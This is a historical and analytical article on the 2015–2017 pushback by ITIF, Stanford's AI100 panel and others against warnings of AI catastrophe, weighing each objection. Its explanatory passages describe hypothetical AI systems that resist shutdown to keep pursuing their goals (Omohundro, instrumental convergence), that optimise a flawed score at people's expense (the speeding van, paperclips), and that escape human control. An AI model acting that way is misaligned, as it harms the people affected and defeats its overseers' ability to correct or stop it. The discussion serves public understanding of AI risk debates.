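# Institutional and industry pushback against warnings of AI catastrophe, 2015–2017

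## The warnings of 2014 and 2015 and the main objections to them

The worry that artificial intelligence (AI) systems might escape human control is nearly as old as the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine clever enough to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. For decades the idea interested mainly specialists and novelists. It reached the general press in 2014 and early 2015, after some famous people read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

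Between June 2015 and July 2017, several institutions variously argued that talk of AI catastrophe was premature, misdirected or harmful. They included the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, DC; a study panel hosted by Stanford University; the Obama White House; and large technology companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Facebook. ITIF called the people who gave the warnings "alarmists".

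Much of the dispute was about which kind of AI people had in mind. Narrow AI, which American officials in 2016 also called "specialized AI", is built for one task or a small family of tasks. Every system in use in 2015 was narrow. That year Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that if robots play soccer very well by 2050, they will still not know how to scramble eggs, according to CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff*. Nobody had built general AI (also "generalized AI", or AGI), which could do most intellectual tasks a person can do, or superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

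### Who warned, and of what

Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*, described the book's three parts: how superintelligence might come about, why the default outcome would probably be catastrophic, and what people might do to prevent that. In *A Difficult Topic* (2015), Bostrom wrote that there was little information about how far off superintelligence was, so people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates. He also wrote that it could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen. He wanted more people to work on controlling such a system, and to start soon.

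Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and suggested national or international oversight. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he then said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He later gave $10 million for AI safety research.

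The physicist Stephen Hawking followed in December. He told the BBC, in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held people back. Bill Gates gave a milder answer in January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him how great an existential threat superintelligence would be. He replied that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but that a few decades later the intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) quoted him as saying he did not want to "stop things or slow things down".

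The open letter of January 2015 was milder than the other warnings in this series. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised it, and more than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, the date of CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The signatories recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". The press described the letter in stronger terms. Gizmodo said it warned that AI might escape control and become an apocalyptic threat, and counted Gates among the signatories, although his name is not on the institute's list of prominent ones. Signing did not imply agreement with Musk's view, and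 the list includes Yann LeCun of Facebook, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Guruduth Banavar of IBM and Oren Etzioni, who would soon become one of the best-known critics of the warnings.

### The careful version and the film version

In a simple example of the careful version of the worry, a company builds a program to drive its delivery vans and instructs it to minimise travel time. A ten-kilometre trip takes 20 minutes at 30 km/h, 10 minutes at 60 km/h and 5 minutes at 120 km/h, so the program gets the best score by driving as fast as the van can go. The company also cared about pedestrians and unbroken parcels, but it put neither into the score, so nothing offsets the gain from going faster, and the program is following its instructions exactly when it drives at top speed.

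Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, stated the general rule in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. For the van, *n* is three (time, pedestrians, parcels) and *k* is one. A penalty for endangering pedestrians raises *k* to two but still leaves out the parcels. The task of making an AI system pursue what people want is called alignment, or in those years "value alignment".

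A company can stop a reckless van, but the larger worry is a system that its owners cannot stop. Bostrom based this worry on two claims that Brundage sets out. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so making a driving program more intelligent would not by itself make it care about pedestrians. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources, help with nearly every final goal. A switched-off van delivers nothing, so a program able to foresee its own shutdown would score better by preventing it. Together, the two theses imply that a faulty goal becomes more dangerous as the system that has it becomes more capable, even if the system has no malice.

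In 2015 nobody had a system capable enough to test these arguments on. The arguments also had careful critics, most of whom questioned how fast the process would be. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence consists of many separate skills with no single place to improve them, so one project was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's machine learning, suspected that growing complexity might limit both computers and people. Brundage reported both objections but thought the book had shown that the matter deserved serious research.

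In the film version of the danger, a machine becomes conscious, resents people and sets out to kill them. The usual reference was Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films. Several films of this kind came out in 2015, among them *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and *Ex Machina*. Reporters also made the comparison. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) likened Hawking's scenario to the *Terminator* movies, though he had mentioned neither hatred nor robots. Bostrom complained of people who could not discuss machine intelligence without bringing up science fiction.

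Many of the rebuttals addressed only the film version of the warning. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, arguing against the "alarmists" in 2015, called it premature to worry about "'Skynet' becoming self-aware". Roger Schank, an AI researcher, wrote that household robots would not form a union, since computers have no human needs. *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) excerpts 32 essays, including Schank's and one by Steve Omohundro, who argued that most systems would meet their goals better by preventing people from turning them off. Schank could be right about needs without weakening Omohundro's argument, because a program that runs a van could do its job better by staying on even if it had no needs. Those who warned share some of the blame for the confusion. Musk's demon story is about a man who wrongly believes he has control, which is close to the careful version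 of the warning, but most people associate the word "demon" with malice.

ITIF's *It's Going to Kill Us and Other Myths About the Future* (2016) did engage with the careful version of the warnings, describing AI systems as "no different than shovels or tractors". A shovel does not choose means to an end, and the argument about shutdown applies only if people build systems that do. The two sides disagreed about whether advanced AI would be like that.

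### Four recurring objections

The argument that it was too early to worry had three premises: (1) only general AI or superintelligence could threaten humanity; (2) both were many decades away; and (3) work on so distant a danger could wait. Atkinson put full autonomy "more like a century than a decade" away. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a program that correctly captions a photograph of a baby with a toy lacks the competence of a person who could do the same. He thought inferring runaway AI from such successes was like seeing a better combustion engine and expecting warp drives. Yet Brooks also wrote that nobody knew how long the remaining research would take, which undermines confident predictions of a century as much as those of a decade. At ITIF's own debate in June 2015, the speakers' estimates ranged from 5 to 150 years, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers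 Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015). Bostrom and Brundage could accept a long timeline and still reject the third premise, because the control problem looked hard and solving it might take the decades available.

According to the controllability argument, people build AI systems and decide what powers and resources those systems get. They can notice a fault and correct it before it does irreversible harm, and they will take the trouble to do so, so advanced AI will either stay under control or never be switched on. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that people would "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time". Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main association of AI researchers, gave the most detailed account. An intelligence explosion, he wrote, needs a system that runs experiments, discovers new simplifying structures,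 designs new computing methods, and then grants its creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He thought only this last step was dangerous, and that engineers could easily limit it, as they do whenever they test a new device. But he was telling his colleagues that they *must* limit it, which is weaker than predicting that everyone will. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher in Bensinger's selection, doubted that everyone would, because once general AI was cheap to build, every large corporation and government would have to use it or fail.

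One objection was that the warnings themselves do harm. The argument is that AI promises large gains in income, health and much else, but public warnings frighten voters and policymakers, who then cut research funds and resist adoption. ITIF (2016) made this its main complaint when it gave the "alarmists" its Luddite Award, a mock prize for opposing technology. Atkinson said there that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" would probably erode support for research, development and adoption, but this was a forecast, and he gave no example of a lost grant. Gizmodo replied that companies were spending billions on AI and that Musk himself had just co-founded OpenAI, a research organisation with $1 billion in pledges. The argument also doesn't establish that people should not warn. For that, the harm would have to exceed whatever the warnings prevent, and nobody can work that out without a view on how large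 the danger is.

The wrong-priority argument is that AI's nearer problems should come first, because attention, money and political will are limited and talk of catastrophe draws effort away from the problems AI is already causing or about to cause in jobs, bias and security. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist and an economist, wrote that all-powerful machines might eventually be a worry, "but first we need to worry about putting machines in charge" of decisions beyond their ability. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier imagined cheap printed drones that kill people. He said the problem would be the drones, whether terrorists or an algorithm directed them, and that focusing on the algorithm was "a massive misdirection". Russell replied that near-term and long-term problems compete for effort less than they seem to, since household robots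 and self-driving cars also need research on value alignment.

The four objections are independent of one another. If general AI had arrived within ten years of 2015, the too-early argument would have failed, but people might still have kept control of it, and public fear might still have reduced research funding. If general AI takes a century and then proves uncontrollable, Atkinson will have been right about the timing even though Carpenter's optimism about control was wrong. If AI funding keeps rising through years of warnings, that would weaken the argument that alarm reduces funding, but it would not show whether a superintelligence would obey. A person can also hold one objection and reject the rest. Atkinson came close to doing so at the June 2015 debate, where he agreed that safety work should already be under way but objected to dwelling on doomsday.

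Some of the objections conflict with each other. ITIF's 2016 list of AI myths included the beliefs that AI will exterminate humanity, destroy most jobs, end privacy and enable bias. But people who argued that jobs, privacy and bias should come before catastrophe had to believe that at least some of those problems were real. The White House clearly believed this about jobs, and its second AI report called for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans whom automation would hurt. ITIF and the Obama administration both pushed back against talk of catastrophe, but they disagreed about much of what should be discussed instead.

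The table lists the main episodes in order, with the objection most prominent in each.

| Date | Episode | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2015 | ITIF holds a debate on whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity | Too-early, cost-of-alarm |
| 21 December 2015 | ITIF nominates "alarmists" for its Luddite Award | Too-early, cost-of-alarm |
| 19 January 2016 | ITIF announces that they have won, with 27 percent of a public vote | Cost-of-alarm |
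| 6 June 2016 | ITIF publishes its report on five AI "myths" | Cost-of-alarm |
| September 2016 | The Stanford panel (the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100) publishes its report on AI and life in 2030 | Too-early, wrong-priority |
| September 2016 | Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a poll of AI researchers | Too-early |
| September 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announce the Partnership on AI | None argued outright |
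| October 2016 | *Wired* publishes an interview with President Obama; the White House issues its first AI report | Too-early, wrong-priority |
| December 2016 | The White House issues its second report, on automation and jobs | Wrong-priority |
| January 2017 | IBM publishes principles that present AI as augmentation, an extension of human abilities and not a replacement for people | Controllability |
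| July 2017 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Elon Musk quarrel in public over AI risk | Cost-of-alarm |

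## The ITIF's Luddite Award and its report on AI myths

ITIF argued against the warnings at a public debate in June 2015, through its Luddite Award that winter, and at greater length in a June 2016 report. Robert Atkinson, its founder and president, spoke for it each time. He had a doctorate in city and regional planning, had written books on the economics of innovation, and treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth.

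### The debate of June 2015

The debate took place in Washington on 30 June. ITIF's invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?*, asked whether the sky was "really falling" and said some people thought the fears "hyperbolic nonsense", but the organisers did not fill the panel with such people. Atkinson sat with Stuart Russell, Manuela Veloso, the roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI in line with human goals. Russell was on the board of the Future of Life Institute, and he and Veloso both had grants from it, as Krakovna (2015) noted in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*.

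According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, Soares told the audience that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars went into making machines more capable every year, while very little time went into getting them to conform to human goals. He said his call to action was not "Stop doing AI". InsideSources quoted him as saying that if he and his colleagues put the chance that AI would kill everyone at five percent, that would be "a huge frickin' deal". About 7.3 billion people were alive in 2015, so a five percent chance would mean 365 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance would mean about seven. Soares was speaking conditionally, and nobody on the panel had a way to measure which probability was closer to the truth.

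Russell said that people would decide whether AI became a threat, and that too few were working to make sure it did not. He compared AI to climate change and nuclear weapons, where an innovation creates a problem and the damage becomes irreversible past a certain point. He also said that more engineering would not solve everything, because people disagree about values, which makes it hard to specify the right goals for a machine.

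Veloso doubted that such machines would ever be built. Computers could be very good at single tasks such as chess, she said, but she did not think the integration of abilities like language and planning was "within the future". She said every technology has some danger, even a hair dryer, but she still wanted more research money for building protections into AI. Arkin did not want AI researchers or roboticists to settle these matters alone. "We are an arrogant crew," he said. Afterwards he suggested to FedScoop that researchers who apply to the National Science Foundation should explain the social implications of their work, though he did not want an ethics panel to review what they wrote.

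Atkinson wanted to double or triple AI research because he believed AI would alleviate poverty and cure diseases. He also supported funding for safety. But he thought that talking in "apocalyptic terms" was moving things in the opposite direction, and he rebuked the other speakers for past statements that suggested to policymakers and the media "that we could all die". FedScoop reported that he accused some of them of advocating Luddism. Soares partly agreed with the complaint about the press, saying it was hard for him to appear in a news article without two pictures of the Terminator.

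ITIF reported afterwards that the speakers disagreed about when superhuman machines might come, with estimates from 5 to 150 years, but generally agreed that researchers should look for ways to make machines perform as designed without unintended consequences. So Atkinson and Soares both supported safety research, but they differed on how likely a catastrophe was and whether anyone should talk about it in public. Those questions are hard to separate, because a legislator whom Soares asks for money will want to know what the money is meant to prevent.

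### The award

ITIF made Atkinson's charge of Luddism official in December. It had started its Luddite Awards only a year earlier, naming them after the English textile workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. Its nominees for 2014 already included "media and pundits" who claimed that robots were killing jobs (ITIF 2015). Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas won in February 2015, with 34 percent of a public vote, for stopping Tesla from selling cars directly to consumers (ITIF 2015). The National Rifle Association came second with 27 percent for opposing smart guns. In March 2015, New Jersey changed its law to let makers of zero-emission cars sell from up to four locations, and ITIF took back the state's award. ITIF put Elon Musk, who owned part of Tesla, at the head of its next list.

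ITIF published ten nominees for the 2015 award on 21 December, together with a report that gave its reasons for each, and opened an online poll to the general public. The entry at the top of the announcement by ITIF (2015) was "alarmists, even including respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking", who touted an AI apocalypse. The next was for people who wanted a ban on "killer robots", Hawking again among them. The other eight had little or nothing to do with AI:

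- Vermont and other states, for limiting automatic licence plate readers
- Europe, China and others, for favouring taxi drivers over car-sharing passengers
- the American paper industry, for opposing e-labelling
- California's governor, for vetoing radio tags in driver's licences
- Wyoming, for "effectively outlawing citizen science"
- the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting broadband innovation
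- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically improved food
- Ohio and other states, for banning red light cameras

On the same Monday, Musk's company SpaceX launched a rocket and landed it back on Earth.

The poll ran for about a month, and on 19 January 2016 ITIF announced that the alarmists had won with 27 percent, the same share that had put the National Rifle Association second a year earlier. This was a clear lead, since an even split would have given each nominee 10 percent, but 73 percent of the votes went to other nominees. The announcement did not give the number of voters. The voters were self-selected and chose from options that ITIF had written, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion and no evidence of expert opinion. Some press coverage misdescribed the poll. Control Global's *Scientists rank the 10 most overhyped AI nightmare scenarios* attributed the public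 vote to scientists in its headline and counted e-labelling and broadband rules as AI scenarios. The British report *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* combined the AI entry with the separate one on autonomous weapons.

*Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a post on the blog of the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine Ubiquity, claimed that a handful of technology companies provided most of ITIF's money and that the prize might be a way to please them. As of July 2026, ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX among the donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. It also lists Uber, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, and two of the 2015 nominations concerned ride-hailing and broadband rules. But the page covers one recent year and gives no amounts, so it doesn't show who funded ITIF in 2015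 or how much they gave. ITIF also received money from foundations, including grants for general operating support listed in the Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*. ITIF's opinions suited donors that sell AI, because those companies gain when governments speed up its adoption. That is a good reason to check ITIF's arguments closely, but it doesn't make any of them wrong.

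### The reasoning behind the nomination, and the replies

Price (2015), in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite' for comparing artificial intelligence*, a report for the *Guardian*, quoted the nomination at length. It began with Bostrom, who in ITIF's account argued that superintelligent machines "will seek to enslave or exterminate us". ITIF wrote that most people are rightly amazed by IBM's question-answering system Watson and the Nest thermostat, but that anyone who expects such products to seize control of the world has misunderstood the technology and its current state. It considered it debatable whether machines will ever have full autonomy, but said it "should not be debatable" that this is a long way off, "more like a century than a decade". ITIF therefore considered worry premature, and argued that doomsday scenarios make it harder for the public, policymakers and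 scientists to support more research funding.

Bostrom was writing about systems that did not yet exist, not about Watson or thermostats, so the weakness of current products matters to his argument only to the extent that it helps predict when those systems will arrive. ITIF was more certain about the timing than its evidence allowed. Six months earlier, specialists on its own panel had given estimates ranging from 5 to 150 years, so they were debating a question that ITIF now called beyond debate. The word "enslave" also implies a motive that the careful version of the warning does not require. Musk is partly responsible for that reading, since he had talked about the *Terminator* films on CNBC in 2014 and compared the danger to Monty Python's Spanish Inquisition because it would be unexpected.

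When the award was announced in January, Atkinson said of Musk and Hawking, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," and added that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk did. These remarks were awkward for the award because ITIF, according to Price, defined a Luddite as someone who "seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". Atkinson's remaining charge was that by "demonizing AI in the popular imagination", Musk and Hawking had given comfort to people who really did oppose technology. That charge depends on the forecast that such talk would reduce support for AI.

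George Dvorsky countered this forecast in Gizmodo by citing company spending and the OpenAI pledges. These are good evidence that a year of famous warnings had not frightened investors off, and AI funding did keep growing afterwards. They are weaker evidence about public money, Atkinson's main concern, and they cannot show how much more people would have spent without the warnings. Dvorsky did have a good answer to the nomination's prediction that the only AI money to survive the "negative campaign" might be for controlling AI rather than enabling it. OpenAI planned to build advanced AI, and one of the leading alarmists was helping to pay for it.

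Dvorsky thought the last seven nominations made sense and objected only to the entries on AI and autonomous weapons. ITIF had defended such weapons because they would spare soldiers and might reduce civilian casualties if they engaged only known combatants. Dvorsky accepted that robots could reduce deaths on the battlefield but doubted that they could tell combatants from civilians. He also expected enemies to build their own and feared an arms race that would end in systems beyond human control.

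The Ubiquity post, first published on Medium on 25 February 2016, was angrier and criticized the practice of giving such awards. From 1975 to 1988 Senator William Proxmire gave out monthly "Golden Fleece Awards" for waste, often to government-supported research. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, believed that the fear of public humiliation had discouraged the risks that research needs. The blogger thought that a think tank that promoted innovation had adopted a practice that harmed innovation. The blogger also disputed that innovation is good in itself, and asked whether the people behind the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which removed ozone-destroying chemicals from commercial use, were Luddites too.

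In the same post, the blogger conceded that some alarms, such as those about vaccines, are unsubstantiated or bogus, and shared ITIF's impatience with them, but thought the honest response was to point out the errors. ITIF had partly done this by publishing reasons along with the "Luddite" label. The blogger also made a personal remark, writing that Atkinson had made no substantive contributions to science and technology. The comparison with Proxmire is also weakened by the blogger's admission that the Luddite Awards had received little attention.

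Other commentators also disliked the label. Inverse's *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual Luddite Award* agreed with ITIF that Skynet was nowhere near and that predictions of it fed public fears, but thought that calling someone a Luddite got in the way of a discussion people ought to have "now rather than later". *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* (2016), a commentary from the radio station WBUR, expressed surprise that anyone could call Musk an opponent of progress when his company was learning to reuse rockets.

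### Five myths

Atkinson made the argument more fully in June 2016, in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths*. He thanked two sceptics, Rodney Brooks and Roger Schank, for their input. A month later he published a shorter version in HuffPost, *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, and named the authors he had in mind. He timed it for a White House discussion of AI's social and economic effects that week, and ITIF (2016) warned that policymakers might otherwise "ratchet back the pace of progress".

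| The "myth" | Atkinson's answer | Author he named |
|---|---|---|
| AI will destroy most jobs | It will raise productivity modestly and leave the overall number of jobs unchanged | Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee |
| AI will make people stupid | It will help people decide better; some skills will fade and new ones will open up | Nicholas Carr |
| AI will destroy privacy | It will have no effect, because existing laws already cover most uses of data | John Markoff |
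| AI will enable bias and abuse | In most cases it will be less biased than people | Cathy O'Neil |
| Smart machines will take over and may exterminate humanity | People will be lucky to get a machine that can make a sandwich | Nick Bostrom |

These claims need quite different evidence. In 2016 people could argue about jobs or bias by looking at a company's payroll or a lending program, but there was no superintelligence to examine. Atkinson nevertheless attributed all five claims to the same "techno-panic", so a reader who found Bostrom far-fetched had a reason to discount O'Neil as well, though she was writing about software already in use.

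He also conceded more about the near-term worries than calling them myths would imply. He accepted that a system may produce discriminatory results because it relies on data that reflect bias, but he disagreed with O'Neil about how much this matters, since human decision-makers are biased too. He may be right on average, but he offered no figures for this in HuffPost. A single program that replaces a thousand prejudiced officials also makes the same mistake repeatedly, whereas the officials' errors would have varied.

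On jobs, he argued that a firm that needs fewer workers has lower costs and passes the savings on through lower prices or higher wages, and that people then spend the money and create jobs elsewhere. This argument is about total employment, so it can be true even while particular workers lose out. The Ubiquity blogger had quoted the economist Paul Krugman on the original Luddites, skilled workers who lost their livelihoods while living standards eventually rose for others.

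### The argument about extinction

Atkinson described the fifth myth as the belief that machines will become superintelligent and "decide they are better off without humans". This is the version of the danger seen in films, but several of his replies, if sound, would also count against the more careful version. He argued that human-level machines were unlikely and certainly not near, and that people would keep control of them even if they were built.

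Atkinson started with hardware and wrote that the processing power of silicon chips "is slowing down", by which he must have meant its growth. But a laboratory can buy more chips. Even if chips never got any faster, a laboratory that went from 100 of them to 10,000 would have a hundred times the computing power. Atkinson could easily have found this objection in Brooks (2015). *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* explained that deep learning, the method behind the recent successes, had improved because of server farms, very large new data sets and "critically" new scientific ideas.

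Brooks's view makes the point about chips nearly irrelevant. In his November 2014 Robohub essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, he argued that faster computers would not by themselves produce human-level intelligence. He noted that winged aircraft had existed for over a century, but engineers had only recently got one to land on a branch as a bird does, chiefly by working out the mathematics of stalling. If more computing power does not bring general AI much closer, slower chips do not delay it much. Atkinson's case therefore required computing power to matter a great deal in one half and very little in the other.

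He also called progress in AI "outside of deep learning" relatively modest. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of simple units on large numbers of examples, and each layer turns its input into a more abstract description. The warnings about AI did not depend on progress in every method, because one would be enough if it kept improving and proved general enough. In 2016 it was an open question whether deep learning was that method, and Brooks had recorded how badly experts had misjudged backpropagation, the algorithm it relies on. Researchers had worked on backpropagation for thirty years, and many were sure it had no future. "They were wrong," he wrote, although he thought that they could easily have been right.

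Nearly all AI was indisputably narrow. Atkinson mentioned this when discussing jobs, but it also matters to the argument about extinction. Brooks illustrated it most vividly with the Roomba, the floor-cleaning robot from a company he had co-founded. It circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects the sound of grit in its suction, and it can find its way around after people move the furniture. Yet it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle, and it has no concept of a house. In 2014 Brooks said that nobody was really trying to connect something like Watson to such a robot, because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. This was strong evidence that the machines of 2014 were harmless, but a forecast also requires knowing how long it would take to overcome these limitations.

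Atkinson next claimed that machines and minds are "completely different systems", so that even major advances would probably not give a machine humanity's intellect, imagination or adaptability. But a machine can work differently from a mind without performing worse. Chess programs search huge numbers of possible moves, which is nothing like how people describe their own thinking, and by 2015 dozens of programs running on laptops had higher rankings than any human had ever achieved.

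Brooks had an answer to the chess example, and Atkinson quoted a version of it. When a person does one thing well, we infer that they can do related things. Someone who plays brilliant chess can normally explain a move and teach a beginner. Brooks called doing the one thing well performance and the wider ability competence, and he argued that we can't infer competence from performance in machines. A chess program does not know that it is playing chess, and it can justify a move only by showing that it leaves the opponent with worse options. Likewise, the program that captioned the photograph of a baby might also label a grotesque collage of baby parts a baby, and it would be useless to a robot that had to pick the baby up.

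This is the best argument in the report, and it justified scepticism about the demonstrations of the day, but it has two limits. First, a system can do harm without competence in Brooks's sense. The chess program beats its opponent without knowing what chess is, and the van that speeds past pedestrians needs only to be good at raising its score. Brooks could fairly reply that a system must understand a great deal about people before it can outwit them, and that chess is no guide to that. Second, the argument concerns the machines that existed then, but Brooks also applied it to "the next few decades".

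Brooks's own forecasts show how little support that extension had. In 2014 he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years" and thought people would be spectacularly lucky to have AI with the intentions of a lizard within thirty years. The same essay cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts' predictions were no different from non-experts', and forecasters in every period tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", which also applies to his own estimate of centuries. In the forum thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one commenter called him "a little glib" and would not dismiss a surprise breakthrough within 25 years, but agreed with most of what he said and thought safety research was probably "mostly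 premature".

In September, Brooks (2017) distinguished the idea of machines that come to dislike people, which he attributed to Hollywood, from the more careful warning about machines that are superhumanly good at tasks but do not share human values. The usual example is a machine that wants only to make paper clips and converts everything within reach into them. Brooks thought no such program could exist, because one clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing people problems. The orthogonality thesis directly counters this argument, because a system can understand a problem without caring about it. A driving program might predict a pedestrian's fear perfectly and still have no term for it in its score. Brooks himself gave a small example of this mechanism when he blamed "poorly designed evaluation functions" for web advertisements that offer him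 a ticket he has already bought. He took this as a sign that such systems were dumb, not superhuman.

He had a stronger point about method. When he questioned the danger, people told him he did not appreciate how powerful general AI would be. He replied that nobody knew its properties because nobody knew how to build it, and that a technology far enough in the future becomes like magic, with no limits anyone can test. Many of the warnings do have this weakness, but not knowing a machine's properties is also a poor basis for promising that it will be safe.

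Atkinson wrote that human-level machines would remain under control "because we would never build them unless they are largely safe" and their benefits outweigh their costs, which he said was true of every technology in the marketplace. He also argued that AI would make fewer everyday mistakes than people, because otherwise nobody would use it. These arguments are partly right, since buyers avoid products that hurt them and makers learn from failures.

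The objections to this argument were all available by early 2016. Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol because companies had sold chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and people who bought refrigerators did not pay for the damage. Buyers and sellers weigh their own costs, and they take account of the costs to everyone else only if a law or treaty makes them. In an arms race like the one Dvorsky described, a government that fears its rivals may build a weapon it thinks is unsafe. The argument also assumes that people can tell whether a machine is safe before they switch it on, a problem Russell thought too few people were working on. Finally, a machine with a 95 percent chance of doing no harm might count as "largely safe", but Soares was worried about the other five percent.

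### Innovation and precaution

Atkinson recommended that policymakers follow "the innovation principle, not the precautionary principle". He said they should assume that AI will be fundamentally good and deal with its risks "if and when they arise", without slowing the technology. ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the precautionary principle as the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry, and bases the innovation principle on the observation that the vast majority of innovations are beneficial and carry little risk. ITIF held that market forces, liability law, existing regulation and light, targeted measures can usually handle the harms that do occur.

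ITIF had a real cost in mind. If AI raised a country's growth from 1.5 to 2 percent a year, average income after thirty years would be about 16 percent higher than without it. A government that delayed AI out of needless fear would cost its citizens that much, although nobody would see the loss. This explains how Atkinson could predict only a modest effect on productivity and still call the cost of going slowly enormous.

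The principle works well for harms that people can see and repair. If the delivery company finds broken parcels in the first week, it changes the program's instructions and loses little by having waited. A precaution that gives up 3 units of benefit is not worth taking against a one-in-ten chance of losing 10, because the expected loss is only 1. It is worth taking against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000, because the expected loss is 10. With a loss that large, it may also be too late to correct anything afterwards. In 2019 ITIF granted that precaution makes sense where the risk of getting something wrong can be catastrophic, but it denied that AI was such a case. It complained that the precautionary principle encourages people to invent worst cases for almost any technology. The complaint is reasonable, since a large enough imaginary loss will justify any precaution. Still, superintelligence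 could be an exception even if most innovations are harmless. To argue that it would not be, ITIF had to rely on its arguments about chips, competence and control.

Atkinson himself did not fully follow the principle of dealing with risks as they arise. At the end of the 2016 report, he asked governments to significantly increase support for AI research, to make AI more powerful but "also safer, more secure, and more transparent". He also called for open discussion of AI's challenges. Safety research is most useful before a fault appears, so funding it in advance goes beyond dealing with risks as they arise.

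## Stanford's 2016 report on AI and life in 2030

Less than three months after Atkinson's report on myths, Stanford University published the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by seventeen people, most of them AI researchers. They took jobs, bias and privacy more seriously than Atkinson did, but they agreed with him that nobody had reason to fear a takeover soon. The report is mostly about cars, hospitals, schools and work, but one short paragraph on the threat to humanity got much of the attention. That paragraph carried more weight than ITIF's argument because many of its authors had built AI systems.

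### From Asilomar to Stanford

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research created the One Hundred Year Study, or AI100. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), he commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. One group studied near-term developments, another studied more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third studied law and ethics. The members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to Horvitz's slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they disagreed about whether to worry about superintelligence, but the panel's findings included a need to study how to specify and control the behaviour of AI systems, and advice to be ready for a jump in the competence of machine learning.

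Horvitz thought the exercise was worth repeating for a century. He took the idea to Stanford in early 2014, and the university accepted it that June. He and his wife Mary funded the endowment, according to GeekWire. A standing committee would recruit a new panel about every five years to assess the state of AI and its effects on people.

Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, included loss of control among the eighteen topics he suggested for these panels. He noted that some people expected superintelligent systems to threaten humanity, and asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would help. He thought people's anxieties should be addressed "even if they are unwarranted", and that studies could do this by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. Another topic was whether premature anxiety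 about losing control might slow or stop valuable research. In his view, people were dying because hospitals and other institutions were slow to adopt AI that already worked, and he expected such delays to keep outweighing the concerns that some had voiced.

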